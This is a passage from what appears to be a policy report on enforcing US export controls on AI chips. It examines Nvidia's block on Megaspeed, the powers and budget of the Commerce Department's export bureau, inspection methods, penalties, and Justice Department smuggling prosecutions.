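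Nvidia can stop indirect sales when it investigates the final buyers, which supports industry-led detection. It blocked several prospective deals involving Supermicro after looking into who would buy the servers, Teter testified, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026). But nobody can tell how often this screening works without knowing how many similar deals Nvidia approved.

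Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but Teter's testimony leaves open whether a concern had already come up inside Nvidia. The earliest internal concern about diversion that Teter could recall "probably" involved Supermicro, and he tentatively dated it to 2025. He did not think it was the matter that led prosecutors to charge Supermicro's co-founder. If the concern came up before Huang's statement, either it did not reach Huang or he did not consider it evidence.

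Teter agreed that Nvidia must not supply a server maker if it knows the servers will go to a cloud company that is diverting chips. That is close to the legal minimum. A company that acts only when it knows this, and has limited information about its customers' customers, will rarely have to stop a sale.

### Who was in charge?

Huang told the committees that Teter had "ultimate control" of export compliance. Teter called it a "team and companywide effort" across departments including sales, finance, legal and shipping. He acknowledged, however, that the compliance department reported to the legal team he oversaw. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said their testimony gave the impression that nobody was in charge.

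At Nvidia, one group reviewed Megaspeed in 2023, others handled its orders, and lawyers dealt with the records requests. Large companies normally divide work this way, but it becomes a problem when information has to reach someone who can stop a sale. Unless one person sees all of it, each department may see nothing unusual in its own part. Nvidia's new chief compliance officer could be that person if the officer can block a sale without the sales department's consent.

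Huang also had a conflict of interest. He has acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, then a senior Megaspeed executive, and conceded that he did not report it to Nvidia's board or the government. He denies giving her sensitive information. He said nobody at Nvidia knew about the relationship, so it could not have affected whether staff told him about the block.

Teter said he learned of the relationship only in November 2026, which supports part of Huang's account. He also testified that Huang did not resist the block. But because Huang kept the relationship secret, nobody could ask him to stay out of decisions about Megaspeed. In 2025 Huang attended a meeting with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed lawyer and two senior Nvidia executives about an investigation in Singapore. Teter then contacted officials. Asked whether Huang had wanted this as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said one "must consider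 the possibility".

Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation after Huang acknowledged the relationship. The board reinstated him as chief executive in November 2026, before the investigation had finished. On 4 December, Nvidia told investors that the investigation was continuing and that it could not file its quarterly report on time, its first delay since 2006.

The inquiry can examine emails, sales records and the no-sell list, so it could establish when the block began and whether anyone overruled the compliance staff. Its findings on Huang's role will be less convincing, because the directors have already decided to bring him back. They can also choose how much to publish.

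### Nvidia's defence

Huang told senators that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted its chips. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled them, but was still investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had done so. He said diversion happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Asked whether he knew of any diversion by Megaspeed, Teter replied, "I don't think I know that even today."

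These statements may all be true, but they would be stronger evidence if Nvidia had completed its inspections. Without opening the crates, it would probably have found no proof either way. The supply chain is complicated, as Huang said, but that explains the missing sales records better than it explains the failure to tell server makers about the block.

Nvidia also points to its new compliance posts and Fleet Intelligence, but its recent record on licensed sales is less encouraging. Teter knew of no checks inside China to confirm that the authorised customers had the H200s Nvidia had delivered there. "I don't think we have," he said when asked whether Nvidia had verified all those shipments. He added that Fleet Intelligence was not well suited to chips of that generation, and he could not recall whether the licences required follow-up inspections. This should have been one of the easier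 checks, because Nvidia knew who the buyers were and had shipped relatively few chips.

Nvidia deserves some credit for the block. Megaspeed was not on a government blacklist in October 2025, so Nvidia could probably have kept selling to it. By Teter's account, Nvidia dropped a customer that had spent billions because Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff see everything. The block cost Nvidia less than that spending might suggest, since other buyers wanted the same chips. It also came after Megaspeed had bought most of its hardware, and after Commerce had requested records and inspected the company. The case gives little reason to think Nvidia would have acted as soon without the government.

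Bloomberg found Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. This makes diversion more plausible, but it doesn't show that Megaspeed supplied the chips, since Gigabyte has not named its Malaysian customer.

If investigators prove that Megaspeed diverted chips, the dates will help show where Nvidia went wrong. Chips that left before October 2025 would point to failures in its customer review and inspections. If chips arrived in November and then disappeared, the main mistake would be its decision not to tell the server makers. If investigators find that no chips were diverted, Nvidia will have been right about Megaspeed, though it could not have confirmed this from unopened crates.

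## What can the Commerce Department find by itself?

BIS can find out things about a buyer like Megaspeed that Nvidia cannot. It can read every seller's export filings and licence applications, subpoena server makers' invoices and ask American intelligence agencies who is behind a company. But these sources don't show where a chip is today. That takes a physical inspection, and outside the United States BIS can inspect a site only if the owner and the host government agree.

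### Where BIS gets its leads

Export filings can reveal patterns that no single seller sees, such as a two-month-old company buying from four server makers at once. They don't cover servers shipped from Taiwan, although BIS learns about some of those from licence applications under its November 2026 rule. The rule may also help BIS find some data centres, because operators that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. BIS will still have to find the dishonest operators that don't apply.

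BIS can also check the paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking exported chips at random and comparing the licence, invoice and export filing with the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's log. If the invoice lists 800 servers and the warehouse logged 500, the difference needs an explanation. They rate this method's effectiveness as low, because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind complicated company structures. But software could do most of the comparing, so BIS could at least catch careless smugglers cheaply.

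Other leads come from competitors, employees and sellers who turned down an order. BIS does not seem to be short of leads. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that his enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". A reform that mainly produces more reports therefore risks repeating the mistake of the DEA, which collected reports of suspicious opioid orders and lost track of them.

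Intelligence agencies may know which companies in China received the chips, something sellers' records cannot show. BIS's Information Triage Unit reviews intelligence on foreign buyers. But Chung, a former intelligence officer, writes in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (2025) that BIS otherwise depends on one-off reports by email or telephone. Chung says this leaves BIS investigating violations after the fact when it could be looking for smuggling routes.

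### How an inspection works

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that an end-use check start with documents. The data centre operator first sends its export licence, end-use statement, delivery logs, a map of its racks and an inventory with serial numbers. It also names the employees who will show the inspectors around, so that the inspectors can check those employees' identities on arrival.

At the site, the inspectors choose chips at random and compare their serial numbers with those reported to BIS and with the operator's own equipment database. They check for tampered labels and test whether the machines work, to rule out replicas like those alleged in the Supermicro case. Serial-number stickers are easy to copy, so a stronger test is to switch on a chip and have it prove its identity with its built-in cryptographic key, but this takes longer. They then take photographs stamped with the time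 and location, and write a report that lists any discrepancies and the operator's explanations.

Inspections can fail if the inspectors don't know what should be there. If a company in Johor bought 10,000 chips through three resellers and sold 4,000 of them to a broker, inspectors without a list would find 6,000 working chips with genuine serial numbers, and nothing would look wrong. The company's own inventory won't help much, because a smuggler would leave the missing chips off it. The inspectors need a list from the sellers, because BIS's own records show only total exports.

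A list of serial numbers would also stop an operator from showing inspectors the same servers at two sites. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an inspector without such a list can still notice that a building is too small to hold the chips its owner has supposedly installed. That would catch a crude front company, but probably not a real data centre that sells some of its servers.

Even a perfect inspection covers only the sites BIS knows about. Avellar and Grunewald cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because it relied heavily on routine inspections of facilities. The agency later began using a broader range of information about each country.

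### Staff, money and the number of chips

The Trump administration wants to nearly double BIS's budget. Congress approved $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The administration had asked for $303 million for that year, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so it may not get the full amount this time either. The table combines Torres's figures for the whole bureau with Kessler's for the enforcement unit.

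| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's whole budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit's budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Most of the new positions would be in the United States, including 290 enforcement agents and 57 people to generate leads and help prosecute cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Agents at home can find straw purchasers in Florida, but BIS needs officers abroad to count servers in Johor, and it may have fewer of them than the table suggests. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said in February 2026 that "only 11 export control officers" were carrying out end-use checks overseas, Lokmat Times reported. Kessler's 25 may include vacant posts or officials with other duties.

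These officers have a lot of chips to watch. Customers headquartered outside the United States buy very roughly 3 million Nvidia chips a year, assuming they account for 30 percent of Nvidia's revenue and pay about $45,000 a chip, the price Megaspeed seems to have paid. Megaspeed's imports in November 2025 alone were worth more than six times the enforcement unit's annual budget.

But inspectors don't have to look at every chip, and large buyers put thousands of them in one building. At 5,000 chips per site, 3 million chips would fill 600 sites a year. If each of the 25 officials made two visits a week for 45 weeks, and one visit in ten concerned AI chips, BIS could inspect 225 of those sites. With 65 officials it could inspect 585, or nearly all of them. With 11 it could inspect 99. These workloads are assumptions, but they suggest that a few dozen more officers could let BIS inspect most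 sites, provided they had lists of serial numbers and permission to enter. Inspectors would still miss chips that a reseller diverted before any data centre installed them.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). There is some evidence for this. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), by the head of export enforcement at BIS, reports that the enforcement unit received $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But fines are a poor way to judge these agents, because the largest ones come from established companies that can pay. An agent who finds 5,000 chips at a bankrupt reseller may do more for national security and bring in no money.

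### What BIS can do without a prosecutor

If BIS suspects a buyer, it can send the seller an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on certain exports without a new public rule. BIS used one in April 2025 to restrict Nvidia's sales of the H20 to China. Such letters could be especially useful against diversion, because a seller told that sales to a named customer need a licence can no longer say it had no reason for suspicion. BIS could send the same letter to Nvidia and all the main server makers, which would have avoided the problem with Nvidia's no-sell list. But a letter binds only the companies that receive it, so a small reseller abroad could keep selling to the buyer.

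The Entity List is public and applies to every seller. Its main weakness is that the owners of a blacklisted company can start another one. In September 2025, BIS tried to fix this by extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but it suspended that change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). Members of Congress complained in July 2026 that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, as Govly's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) reports. Smugglers set up new companies all the time, so the list becomes less useful the longer it goes without additions.

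BIS also keeps an Unverified List of foreign companies whose legitimacy it cannot confirm. Exporters must get a written statement from a company on this list before they ship to it. Chung considers these statements easy to game and wants BIS to add companies to the list much sooner, using intelligence about their links to the Chinese government. This would be sensible, since BIS could warn sellers without first having to prove smuggling.

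An order denying export privileges is much harsher. It bars a company from any dealings in goods covered by the EAR. To prevent an imminent violation, BIS can issue a temporary order without a hearing. BIS issued a denial order against the Chinese phone maker ZTE in April 2018, and within a month ZTE said it had stopped its main operations. Such an order would do much less harm to a shell company that has already resold its chips.

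BIS can also impose civil fines of up to $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Peters wants Congress to raise the maximum, and points out that the law on arms exports allows about $1.2 million per violation. But raising the fixed sum to that level would hardly matter for AI chips, because twice the transaction value is already higher for orders above $600,000, which would buy about 13 of the newest chips. To deter larger sales, Congress would have to raise the multiple.

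### Large fines, but few for AI chips

Penalties from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler. In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay another $252 million, the second-largest BIS penalty ever. It had shipped machines worth about $126 million to China through its Korean subsidiary, which assembled them, according to BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

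The buyer was SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. According to *Applied Materials to pay $252 million BIS penalty*, BIS had sent Applied Materials an is-informed letter about SMIC in September 2020. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December. Applied Materials (2026) attributed its shipments to a "misunderstanding" of the rules. TrendForce reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without taking action.

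The Applied Materials case shows that BIS is willing to impose the maximum legal penalty on a large American company. That is a change from 2024, when it fined the chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000 for sending $17.1 million of wafers to a SMIC subsidiary, as Supply Chain Dive noted. GlobalFoundries had reported its own violation, which partly explains the difference. But BIS penalised Applied Materials more than three years after the company's last illegal shipment. If an AI chip case took as long, buyers in China would have used the chips for much of their useful life before anyone paid a fine.

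The case is also weak evidence about BIS's ability to find smuggled AI chips. Applied Materials is a well-known company that shipped enormous machines through its own subsidiary to a famous Chinese customer. A reseller that hides its buyer behind three shell companies is much harder to catch.

BIS's other large civil cases are similar. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reported nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the previous year for illegally sending semiconductor technology to China. Applied Materials and Cadence account for more than four-fifths of that, including $95 million that Cadence paid over chip-design software. Kessler also cited a $36 million settlement with Bosch over micro-electronics and car software. The only AI chip case he mentioned was the Supermicro indictment, which the Justice Department brought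 with help from BIS agents.

Some of this is understandable, because AI chip smuggling is a newer problem, investigations take years, and BIS may hold back a civil penalty while prosecutors build a criminal case. Still, the rise in fines is little evidence that BIS has become better at finding smuggled AI chips.

### Intelligence, better data and rewards for insiders

Chung proposes moving about ten specialists from the CIA, the National Security Agency and other agencies into BIS. He says this would need no new law or budget, only agreements between the agencies. The team could map smuggling routes every day and give sellers declassified warnings about how shell companies operate. Companies might worry that anything they told BIS would reach American spies, so Chung recommends keeping their compliance reports separate from intelligence work and having inspectors general check that this happens.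 Gerut reports that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wants to go further and combine BIS with the Treasury's sanctions office and other agencies. A merger might eventually work better, but Chung's team could start much sooner.

BIS also needs better records. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) called on Commerce to improve its information sharing and workforce planning. Avellar and Grunewald propose an online platform where software would compare documents that companies upload, and a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners. The registry seems the most valuable of these ideas, because inspectors now have no such list.

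Rewards for whistleblowers could bring BIS information that no database contains. The Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The House had not yet voted on it in June. The bill would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties BIS collects because of their information (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026). BIS would have 120 days after enactment to open a secure website for reports (New Kerala, 2026).

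For a penalty as large as Applied Materials', the reward would be between $25 million and $76 million. That could persuade a sales manager at a server maker to hand over messages that prove what the company knew, which is the evidence BIS finds hardest to get. The reward offers much less to a warehouse worker in Malaysia whose employer will never pay a fine. Congress could fix this by also paying a fixed sum for each diverted chip that a tip helps BIS find.

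### Why BIS needs other countries' consent

Avellar and Grunewald argue that even $450 million would not fully close BIS's resource gap. BIS officers also have no police powers abroad, and more funding would not change that. To trace chips through a foreign company, they may need its records and access to its buildings, and they depend on the host government for both.

BIS does have some leverage. In October 2022 it announced that if a government prevented an end-use check for 60 days, BIS could put the company on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days on the Entity List. The threat matters to a company that wants to keep buying American chips, but not to one that plans to disappear. It also works only if BIS uses the policy. When lawmakers asked Peters in February 2026 about delays to checks in China, he said he had "not yet seen evidence" of requests being blocked for long periods,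 but agreed that year-long delays would not be reasonable, according to Lokmat Times.

One proposal would avoid some of these visits. BIS would choose serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner whose chip was already in Shenzhen would struggle to return it in time. Avellar and Grunewald think the burden would be small, because data centres already replace faulty chips. One study found that about 0.45 percent of A100s and H100s needed replacing each year. Newer chips in liquid-cooled racks would probably be harder to remove. Embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, and BIS would need the legal power to make owners comply, which it could get by making returns a condition of the export licence.

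Singapore says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but it can prosecute fraud under its own laws. In February 2025 it brought the $390 million fraud case against three people accused of lying to server suppliers about where the goods would end up. This makes the end-user certificates that BIS recommends more useful, because a false certificate can give local police a crime to investigate even where sending the chips to China is legal.

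In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or tranship high-performance American AI chips. A smuggler who moves servers from Johor to Shenzhen without a permit now breaks Malaysian law as well as American law. But customs officers can enforce this rule only on shipments they recognise as AI chips, and smugglers already relabel chips to disguise them. Malaysia also wants foreign data centres, so it has reasons both to prevent smuggling and to avoid scaring off investors. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes a related dilemma across South-East Asia, where governments have to stop illegal diversion while deciding how closely to tie their technology to the United States or China.

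Taiwan matters because so much of the hardware ships from there. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of companies that Taiwanese exporters may not supply without a licence. Congress has since provided for a BIS officer in Taiwan, according to Gerut. The officer could ask local authorities to obtain a server maker's sales records within days of a discovery like the one in Shanghai. Those records might lead investigators to the Malaysian buyer before it closed.

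The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is now trying to put pressure on governments as well as companies. In its November 2026 rule, it warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under American export rules. The threat may persuade governments that have ignored smuggling to act, but it could also make honest ones reluctant to report what they find, since each case might count against them. BIS could reduce that risk by promising easier licences to countries that open their data centres to inspection and prosecute smugglers.

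## What does the Justice Department add?

BIS can fine a company and cut it off from American goods, but only the Justice Department can seek a prison sentence. The department says that by mid-November 2026 it had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration. On 8 December it charged another defendant, in the first American indictment connected with Megaspeed.

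### How an export case becomes criminal

Prosecutors must prove wilfulness beyond reasonable doubt. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about gun sales, the Supreme Court held that a defendant normally has to know that the conduct was unlawful, but does not have to know which law it broke.

Smugglers' own messages sometimes provide the proof. In March 2024 Matthew Kelly, a marketing executive from New York, allegedly drafted a message seeking partners to help move Nvidia chips to China. His associate Stanley Yi Zheng replied 28 minutes later, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA", according to court records quoted by Gerut. A seller that never asks where its chips are going leaves no such messages, so criminal law works better against people who organise smuggling than against companies that avoid learning about it.

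Inside the United States, BIS agents can carry out search warrants, make arrests and seize goods that are about to be exported illegally. But they cannot bring criminal charges, and they need prosecutors to use a grand jury, a panel of citizens that meets in secret. A grand jury can order banks, freight companies and employees to produce records or testify, and it decides whether to indict. BIS can subpoena records too, but a dishonest company may hand over only the harmless ones. With a search warrant from a judge, agents can instead take phones and computers without warning. Prosecutors, unlike BIS, can also offer a suspect a lighter charge in return for testimony.

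The Justice Department can also ask a foreign government to arrest a suspect and send him to the United States, which BIS can't do. Extradition normally requires a treaty and conduct that is a crime in both countries. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Taiwan. It does have treaties with Singapore and Malaysia, where it helps if the smuggler also lied to a supplier, because fraud is a crime there too.

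### What a company gains by confessing

The department's National Security Division, which oversees export prosecutions, tells companies in advance how it will treat those that report their own crimes. Under the policy it published in March 2024, a company that came forward promptly, cooperated fully and fixed the cause could normally expect a non-prosecution agreement and no fine. The company still had to give up its profit from the illegal sales, and it had to report to the division itself, not only to BIS.

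In May 2024 the division declined to prosecute MilliporeSigma, a biochemical supplier that had reported a scheme to ship its products to China with false export papers. Prosecutors charged the people involved instead.

The offer is less attractive than it sounds to a company that has already broken the law. Suppose the company made $10 million from illegal sales. If it confesses, it loses the $10 million. If prosecutors convict it, it could lose the $10 million and pay a $20 million fine, for a total of $30 million. Confessing is then cheaper only if the chance of conviction is above one in three, and Epoch AI's median guess is that only a quarter of diversion comes to light at all. This calculation leaves out legal costs, the loss of export rights and the risk that an employee reports the company first, all of which favour confessing.

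AI chip cases may also fall outside the most generous terms. Under the 2024 policy, a company could lose the presumption of leniency in certain circumstances, such as when senior managers were involved, profits were large or the exported goods were especially sensitive. A large sale of Nvidia's best chips to China could easily meet all three conditions.

The policy also offers no reward to a seller that refuses a suspicious order and reports it to the government, because that seller has no crime to disclose.

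### Who raised the alarm?

The Department of Justice did not name the 17 defendants, but they are probably the 16 people and one company charged in six known cases. The table lists them in the order the charges became public.

| Case | Alleged value | Shipments or orders | Charges | Who first raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California (2 people) | Tens of millions of dollars | October 2022 to July 2025 | August 2025 | Unclear |
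| Janford Realtor, Florida (4 people) | 400 A100s shipped, other orders stopped | October 2024 to January 2025 | November 2025 | Unclear |
| Operation Gatekeeper (3 people, 1 company) | At least $160 million, including failed attempts | October 2024 to May 2025 | Public in December 2025 | Unclear |
| Supermicro (3 people, a fourth added later) | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it sent to China | 2024 to 2025 | March 2026, expanded in December | Unclear, though BIS says it spotted Megaspeed in 2024 |
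| Kelly, Zheng and English | $170 million for the first order, nothing delivered | October 2023 and April 2024 | March 2026 | Nvidia and Supermicro |
| EarthMade Computer, California (1 person) | More than $300 million | 2023 to 2024 | September 2026 | Unclear |

Companies clearly raised the alarm in one case, and the last column is otherwise almost empty. The table is therefore weak evidence that companies find most of the smuggling, or that the government does.

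The department could fill the gaps with little effort by stating, each time it announces a case, whether the first lead came from a company, an agency, an informant or a journalist. When it has to protect an informant, it could still include the case in a yearly total.

### The case that companies reported

Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off federal law enforcement about Kelly, Zheng and their associate Tommy Shad English, according to the criminal complaint described by The Daily Signal. Prosecutors say the three began working together in May 2023. That October, English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, using Thai companies as the supposed buyers. About 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China.

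One company's compliance checks stopped the order, Gerut reported. English tried again in April 2024 with an order for 500 servers through another Thai company, but that sale also failed, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed*. In March 2026 the department charged all three with conspiring to commit smuggling and export violations, according to its announcement, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Zheng was in jail without bail in May, and prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges.

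Nvidia says its checks on buyers have led to prosecutions, and this case supports that claim. It is the best evidence so far for industry-led detection, because the sellers refused the orders, told the government and kept the chips out of China. But the suspects do not seem to have been very skilled. English allegedly boasted to the others in a group chat called "GPU Partnership" about faking company documents.

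### The Supermicro case

The scheme inside Supermicro allegedly began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). English placed his first order that same month. If the charges in both cases are true, Supermicro's staff helped stop an outsider's scheme while one of its founders was starting a much larger one.

The founder is Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who was also a director and senior vice president. Prosecutors charged him in March 2026 with Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. They allege that a company in South-East Asia ordered servers as if for its own use, then had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully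 Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

The buyer was hard to overlook. It ranked 11th among Supermicro's customers worldwide in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million of purchases, Fortune (2026) reported.

In August 2025 Supermicro audited a warehouse where the servers were supposed to be, and the conspirators allegedly filled it with dummy servers. They displayed some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspectors arrived, security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. In all, the conspirators allegedly staged thousands of dummies.

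The company and the government both made inspection visits, but many of the servers had gone months earlier, and dummies were set out for both visits. The department has not explained what prompted either visit or whether the dummies fooled anyone. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer not involved in the case, told Fortune (2026) that Supermicro's compliance staff had apparently not detected the scheme. But someone at the company ordered the audit and may have had suspicions.

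Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

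Liaw's trial may show how the investigation began. The court postponed the trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Liaw's lawyer had revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro, which could matter to the defence, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026).

### The link to Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, to the same case. They allege that the conspirators diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and for buyers in China. The department said one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according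 to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Megaspeed, which has denied smuggling, is not one of the three defendants.

The new charges raise the possibility that Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips smugglers have moved is too high. Epoch's list of known cases counts Supermicro and Megaspeed, its two largest entries, separately. If the two cases involve some of the same servers, the list counts those servers twice.

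The Justice and Commerce Departments say Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. That is plausible, since Nvidia's lawyer has testified that officials were asking about Megaspeed by late that year. But the departments published their account in November 2026, when they were under public pressure over the case, and did not say what the suspicious activity was.

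### Stopping chips before they leave

In two of the other cases, agents caught some of the chips in time. The first person convicted in Operation Gatekeeper was Alan Hao Hsu, who pleaded guilty in October 2025 together with his company, Hao Global. He had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina, according to Covering Katy, and about $50 million worth, less than a third, reached China.

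The department also seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, as it reported in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for February 2026. Agents arrested two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, late in 2025. Yuan allegedly helped invent a story to persuade the authorities to release chips they had detained.

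*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the Florida defendants allegedly shipped 400 A100s to China and received $3.89 million in wire transfers. Gerut reported that law enforcement stopped two more attempts, one involving 50 H200s and the other ten supercomputers containing H100s. Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li were among four people involved, according to TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* (2026).

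Government checks abroad have also produced evidence. According to the complaint in the ALX Solutions case, an American export control officer in Singapore could not confirm that a shipment had reached its supposed customer there.

In the most recent of the six cases, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, on 1 October 2026 for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, the department announced in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). In one transaction he allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and sent them to Kuala Lumpur. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that an alleged accomplice later told a Malaysian official the servers had gone to a buyer in China. So the official had apparently asked about the servers, but it is not clear whether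 that started the American investigation.

Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. Shipping companies do not normally buy AI servers for themselves, so the payments were a strong warning sign. EarthMade's bank could see them, but the server maker had no access to that information.

### Where prosecution falls short

Most prosecutions come too late to keep the chips out of China. Prosecutors indicted Lui almost two years after the last payments they described, and the Supermicro defendants about ten months after the $510 million of shipments. Rybicki told Gerut that most export investigations take years.

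The charges also seem to cover a fairly small part of the trade. In the six cases, chips worth about $860 million reached China, according to prosecutors or court papers. At the prices in the Supermicro case, Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be worth about $12 billion. On these very rough figures, the charges cover 7 percent of the trade. Even if all $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case went to China, the share would be about 24 percent.

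Defendants abroad may never stand trial. Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the first Supermicro charges, and China won't hand over its own buyers. Prosecutors can break up the American end of a network, but a buyer in Shenzhen can then look for another broker.

Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, also sees a gap at the start of the chain. In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, he points out that export law does not stop Chinese firms from buying chips inside the United States, so prosecutors often charge smugglers only with evading customs. He wants Congress to make sellers check their customers more carefully before the goods reach a port. The gap is narrower than he suggests, because prosecutors charged Kelly's group with conspiracy although no chips had left the country.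 But they had text messages to prove the group's intent, and without such evidence an American shell company that buys servers looks like any other domestic customer.

A criminal case can also delay civil action. Courts sometimes pause civil proceedings so that a defendant doesn't have to choose between defending himself and staying silent. Grand jury secrecy limits what prosecutors can pass to BIS for a civil case, and BIS may have to put off warning other sellers in case the suspect finds out.

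Something like this may have happened with Megaspeed. The Justice Department took over the case after BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company in June 2025. Four months later Megaspeed was still not on a government blacklist, and in November it imported about $787 million of Nvidia chips. Nobody has shown that the criminal investigation held BIS back, but an early warning to server makers could have stopped those sales.

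### Why prison matters

The best argument for prosecution is that it reaches people whom a company's fine does not. Suppose a sales manager stands to earn $2 million from illegal orders. If BIS fines his employer, the shareholders pay and he may lose only his job, but he would have to serve a prison sentence himself. A 10 percent chance of five years in prison averages out to six months, and many people would turn down $2 million at that risk. Liaw faces a maximum of 30 years on the original three counts, though judges rarely impose the maximum.

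The threat of prison also produces evidence. Sun pleaded guilty as part of a deal with prosecutors, and Patel notes that such pleas often lead to testimony against other defendants. Investigators could learn more from a broker who knows which companies placed the orders and where the servers went than from another warehouse inspection.

But a smuggler who thinks the risk of arrest is 1 percent rather than 10 percent faces an expected sentence of less than three weeks. Longer sentences would help a little. To make the threat credible, prosecutors need more cases like Kelly's, in which someone noticed the order and reported it before the servers left.

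## How independent is the government of the companies it investigates?

The effectiveness of government-led detection depends on how independent the government is of the companies it watches, because a tip about a suspicious order leads to an arrest only if officials decide to pursue it. In the model of a seller's incentives, *p* is the chance that the authorities catch and penalise a diversion. Suppose investigators find a quarter of all diverted chips and could win every case. If half of those cases stall inside the government, *p* falls from 25 to 12.5 percent, and investigators would have to find twice as many chips to compensate.

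Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. It can happen without bribes if the agency relies on a company for technical advice, or if its political leaders want the company to do well. Both seem to apply to BIS and Nvidia. The Megaspeed investigation is the best-documented test of whether such ties affect investigations, though many of the claims about it come from unnamed officials.

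### How the Megaspeed investigation changed hands

Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, according to a joint statement from the Departments of Justice and Commerce.

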